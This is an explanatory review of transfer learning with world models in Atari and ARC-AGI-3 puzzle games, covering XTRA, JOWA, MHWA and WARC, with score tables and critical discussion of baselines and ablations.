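Pretrained policies and value functions depend on what the source games reward. A world model instead predicts the next situation, and usually the reward, from the recent screens and an action. Much of what it predicts can be the same in games with different goals. A shot usually keeps moving in a straight line, a wall stops the player, and pushing the joystick to the right usually moves the player's craft to the right. An agent that has learned such regularities could use its practice to learn what is new in the target game.

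Some of the transferred model's predictions will still be wrong. Rewards differ from game to game, and training data from Pong alone includes no bricks that disappear when the ball hits them. Even within one game, a variant with faster bombs or a narrower paddle can make old predictions wrong.

### How an agent plans with a world model

With a world model, an agent can try out moves without playing them. It predicts the results of several sequences of actions, adds up the predicted rewards, and uses a value estimate for everything after the last predicted step. When the agent looks two steps ahead, the total is

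r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² max Q(s₂, a),

where r₀ and r₁ are the predicted rewards and s₂ is the predicted situation after both moves. Suppose the agent's value function gives 0.6 for left and 0.5 for right, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

| First move | Predicted r₀ | Predicted r₁ | Best value at s₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.28 |

The agent moves right, although its value estimates alone would have sent it left. It then plans again from the real next screen.

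This could help in a new game, where old values are often wrong. In the earlier example with situations A, B and C, a changed reward at C took three rounds of updates to reach A. An agent that planned three steps ahead would take the new reward into account at A as soon as its model predicted it. But each prediction starts from the previous one, so if the model puts the ball in the wrong place, its later predictions will probably be wrong too.

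### XTRA

Xu, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea with a method called XTRA. It builds on EfficientZero, an agent designed to learn an Atari game from 100,000 decisions. EfficientZero has three main parts:

- The representation network turns the last few frames into a compact set of numbers.
- The dynamics network takes these numbers and an action, and predicts the next set of numbers and the reward.
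- The prediction network outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward.

Before each move, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search to run 50 simulations with the dynamics network, exploring promising sequences of moves more than others. The model learns to predict rewards, values and the moves that the search prefers, so what it learns depends partly on the goals of the source games. It represents the next frame as a set of numbers without generating an image, and an extra loss keeps those numbers close to the ones computed from the real frame.

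XTRA has three steps:

1. Train a separate EfficientZero teacher on recorded play from each source game, about a million decisions per game.
2. Distil the teachers into one network.
3. Fine-tune this network on 100,000 decisions of its own play in the target game, while continuing to train it on the source recordings.

Distillation was necessary because a network trained directly on several games scored poorly in all four games that Xu and colleagues checked. Continuing to train on the source games is meant to prevent forgetting, since an agent's first attempts at a new game are poor training data, and training on them can quickly overwrite what it learned before.

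A source game can also pull the network's weights in a direction that is bad for the target. XTRA therefore multiplies each source game's loss by a number η between 0 and 1:

L = L_target + Σ η_i L_i.

To set η_i, the method compares the gradient g_i from source game i with the gradient g from the target game:

similarity = (g_i · g) / (‖g_i‖ ‖g‖).

The similarity is 1 if both games would change the weights in the same direction and −1 if they would change them in opposite directions. η_i is the share of updates in a block for which the similarity exceeds 0.1. A similarity of 0.11 counts as much as one of 0.9, so the rule mainly filters out source games that conflict with the target or have little to do with it. All source games keep a weight of 1 for the first 10,000 steps, until there is enough target data for a meaningful comparison.

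### Results in similar games

Xu and colleagues chose five shooting games and five maze games. For each target game, they used the other four games of the same type as sources. The table gives average scores over five seeds. XTRA uses a larger representation network than the original EfficientZero, so the third column gives scores for that larger network trained from scratch. Each of the last three columns gives scores for XTRA with one part removed.

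| Target game | EfficientZero | Larger network from scratch | XTRA | No continued source training | No pretraining | No reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 1,027 | 1,042 | 1,295 | 1,246 | 1,258 | 1,164 |
| Carnival | 3,022 | 2,784 | 3,861 | 3,544 | 2,370 | 3,072 |
| Centipede | 3,323 | 2,751 | 5,681 | 3,833 | 6,323 | 5,484 |
| Demon Attack | 11,523 | 4,691 | 14,141 | 6,382 | 9,487 | 51,046 |
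| Phoenix | 10,955 | 3,071 | 14,580 | 10,797 | 9,011 | 22,874 |
| Alien | 695 | 642 | 955 | 723 | 704 | 634 |
| Amidar | 110 | 84 | 90 | 122 | 71 | 70 |
| Bank Heist | 246 | 245 | 305 | 280 | 225 | 261 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,281 | 1,173 | 1,460 | 1,011 | 1,123 | 809 |
| Wizard of Wor | 1,033 | 929 | 985 | 1,246 | 654 | 264 |
| Mean, EfficientZero = 100 | 100 | 79 | 123 | 104 | 96 | 138 |
| Median, EfficientZero = 100 | 100 | 91 | 125 | 112 | 85 | 104 |

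XTRA beat EfficientZero by 23% on average, with the largest advantage early in training. The agents learned from their own play and were limited to 100,000 steps, whereas Mandi and colleagues found little or no benefit from pretraining Rainbow under the same limit.

The largest gain was 71%, in Centipede, but it did not depend on pretraining. An agent that started from random weights and trained on the source recordings alongside Centipede did even better. Training the larger network from scratch gave a mean of 79 across all ten games. Pretraining alone raised it to 104, using source games only during fine-tuning raised it to 96, and doing both raised it to 123. Doubling the amount of target data in each update did not help the larger network, so bigger batches alone do not explain the gain.

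XTRA scored 18% lower than EfficientZero in Amidar and 5% lower in Wizard of Wor. It still beat the larger network trained from scratch in both games, so the network's size, rather than the source games, may have caused the lower scores. However, the pretrained agent scored higher in both games without continued training on the source games, so the reweighting did not prevent all the harm from them.

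Removing the reweighting raised the mean to 138, but only because the Demon Attack score rose from 14,141 to 51,046. Without that game, the mean is 104, compared with 123 for the full method. Equal weights worked especially badly in the maze games, and the Wizard of Wor score fell by three quarters.

Scores can also vary widely between runs of the same game. XTRA's five runs in Demon Attack ranged from 8,051 to 27,574, and three ended below EfficientZero's average. In Centipede, all five runs finished above EfficientZero's average for that game.

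### Dissimilar games

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues pretrained one network on eight games: Carnival, Centipede, Phoenix, Pooyan, River Raid, Video Pinball, Wizard of Wor and Yars' Revenge. They then fine-tuned it separately on each of five other games. Compared with EfficientZero's published scores, XTRA gained 38% in Assault, 37% in Krull, 14% in Hero and 5% in Battle Zone, and lost 32% in Seaquest.

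The paper reports that the mean human-normalised score rose from 129% to 187%. Almost all of this increase came from Assault and Krull, where agents already play far above human level. The average of the five percentage changes is only 12%.

The loss in Seaquest is probably not negative transfer, because the same larger network scored 771 without any source games and 750 with all eight, while the original EfficientZero scored 1,100. The mean human-normalised score was 123% with no source games, 165% with two, 174% with four and 187% with eight, so most of the benefit came from the first two, Phoenix and Video Pinball. Those two sources raised the score by 31% in Krull, an adventure game that resembles neither.

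But dissimilar sources do not always help. When Xu and colleagues pretrained agents on four maze games and fine-tuned them on the five shooters, the agents did about as well as EfficientZero trained from scratch. Pretraining on four shooters helped considerably. If the model had mainly learned general facts about motion and collisions, the maze games should have helped too.

### Which part of the model transferred

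To find out where the gains came from, Xu and colleagues copied only some of the pretrained networks and gave the others random weights. In the five shooters, copying the representation network alone helped only slightly. Adding the dynamics network produced most of the gain, while adding the prediction network, which produces the policy and value estimates, made no significant difference.

This is the best direct evidence from Atari that a model of a game can transfer where a policy does not, but it only covers transfer between shooters. The dynamics network also can't be tested alone, because it takes its input from the representation network, and the prediction network is small enough that the agent may relearn it quickly.

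Before fine-tuning, the pretrained agents scored below random play in six of the ten similar games. A transferred model can't make up for predicted rewards and values that are wrong for the new game. Xu and colleagues describe the agents' zero-shot ability as notable, and in Phoenix the agent scored 8,073, about ten times the random score.

The researchers also pretrained CURL, an agent without a world model, on the same source games. Its mean score, with EfficientZero at 100, fell from 74 without pretraining to 72 with it. The comparison with XTRA is not quite fair, because CURL had neither teachers nor continued training on the source games. XTRA without that continued training is a closer match, and it still gained 25 points over the same network trained from scratch. The teachers might explain some of the remaining difference between XTRA's gain and CURL's.

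### Five held-out games

XTRA learns a target game by playing it, whereas *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives its model a small recording of each target game. The model, JOWA, is a transformer with up to 150 million weights. A separate network turns each frame into 36 codes. From the codes and actions so far, JOWA predicts the next frame's codes, the sign of the reward and whether the game will end. It also estimates action values with conservative Q-learning. All these outputs share the same transformer, so learning to predict the game also shapes the features used to estimate the values.

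JOWA chooses a move by planning two steps ahead. It keeps a few promising action sequences, extends each with its highest-valued actions, and adds up rewards and values as in the formula above. In the source games, this planning raised the score from 51% to 79% of human level.

Cheng and colleagues pretrained JOWA on 15 games, then fine-tuned it on Gravitar, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Robotank and Yars' Revenge. For each target game, they used 5,000 decisions from the last fifth of a recorded DQN run, which is less than six minutes of play.

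*MHWA* (2026) repeats this test with a smaller model of 77 million weights, designed to reduce the errors that build up over several predicted steps. One part of the network reads only every fourth code and supplies slowly changing context. Another part predicts every code, using that context to choose two of four specialised subnetworks. The table gives scores for both models, and for JOWA's largest version when trained from scratch.

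| Game | Random play | JOWA from scratch | JOWA pretrained | MHWA pretrained | Fully trained DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 173 | 83 | 273 | 311 | 473 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 787 | 2,017 | 1,805 | 3,086 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 8.8 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| Robotank | 2.2 | 11.0 | 25.0 | 11.0 | 63.9 |
| Yars' Revenge | 3,093 | 6,507 | 17,506 | 17,699 | 18,090 |
| Interquartile mean, DQN = 100 | 0 | 18 | 65 | 64 | 100 |

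Pretraining helped JOWA in all five games and raised its interquartile mean from 18 to 65. Nearly all the source games involve shooting and none has a paddle, so close similarity to the source games does not easily explain the gains in Pong and Ms. Pac-Man.

As with scaled Q-learning, a large network trained from scratch on so little data is probably a weak baseline, and in Gravitar it scored below random play. Cheng and colleagues did not include a small network trained from scratch. They also reported each agent's best score from any point in fine-tuning, and choosing that stopping point requires playing the target game.

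Even with recordings from the first fifth of DQN's training, the pretrained JOWA reached 38, about twice what the network trained from scratch achieved with expert play.

MHWA has no version trained from scratch for comparison, so its score of 64 doesn't measure transfer. MHWA nearly matches the largest JOWA while using about half as many weights, and it slightly beats a JOWA with 70 million weights, which scored 60. In Robotank, MHWA scored no higher than JOWA did without pretraining. The paper acknowledges that the benefit varies across games.

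Cheng and colleagues' comparison with other pretrained methods has the same problem. A multi-game decision transformer scored 38 and scaled Q-learning 36, while FICC, which also pretrains a model of the game's dynamics, scored 58. JOWA and FICC, the two methods with world models, scored higher than the others, but they might also have done so without pretraining. The results also don't show how much JOWA's predictions helped in the new games, because the tests with and without planning used only source games.

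### Learning the rules of puzzle games

An agent's score depends both on what its model has learned about a game and on how well the agent explores and plans. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) measured the model's predictions directly, using ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based puzzle games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The games have no random events, and players must work out the rules.

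The WARC model predicts the next grid from the last three grids and actions. The researchers pretrained it on recordings of people playing 16 or 17 games, then tested it on recordings of games it had not seen. After predicting each move's result, WARC trained on the actual result. The human players chose all the moves, so poor exploration could not affect the results.

Copying the previous grid predicts 98.8% of cells correctly, because most cells do not change. Onoda and colleagues therefore used the games' programs to find which cells each rule changes, and measured accuracy only on those. They followed 69 rules, such as one that rotates a piece, and counted each occurrence of a rule as an exposure. The table shows the average accuracy over all exposures up to the 10th and the 100th.

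| Model | Up to 10 exposures | Up to 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then trained on the new game | 53% | 74% |
| Pretrained, no training on the new game | 18% | 18% |
| From scratch, trained on the new game | 16% | 37% |

This measures transfer more cleanly than the JOWA or MHWA measurements do, because it shows the effects of pretraining and of training on the new game separately. Pretraining helped little by itself but made learning much faster.

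The researchers then varied the number of source games, using a modified WARC and five held-out games. As pretraining grew from two games to eight, the error on changed cells fell from 35.2% to 31.5%, then levelled off. The share of grids with at least one wrong cell kept falling up to 20 games. The benefit of broader pretraining appeared only after training on a held-out game; before that, no version predicted more than 3% of grids perfectly. The researchers pretrained each version with only one seed and had tuned the training method on the same five games, so exactly where the error levels off is uncertain.

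A quickly learned rule can also be too broad. Once WARC had learned how an object moves, it often predicted that the object would pass through a wall the first time one blocked its path. It predicted no change for only 58% of the cells that should have stayed the same, compared with 89% for the version that did not train on the new game. After at least five blocked moves, it matched or outperformed that version. The same could happen in Atari, where a shot that destroys an enemy in one game may bounce off a shield in another.

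Better predictions also improved play, but only to a limited extent. Onoda and colleagues combined WARC with a program that explores each game and prefers moves whose predicted results look new. The program cleared the first level in 30% of runs without WARC, 32% with a WARC that did not train on the new game, and 46% with one that did. They did not test a WARC trained from scratch here, so it is unknown how much pretraining helped the program play. With a perfect model of each game, the program cleared the first level in 61% of runs, but it never cleared a level in four of the 20 games.
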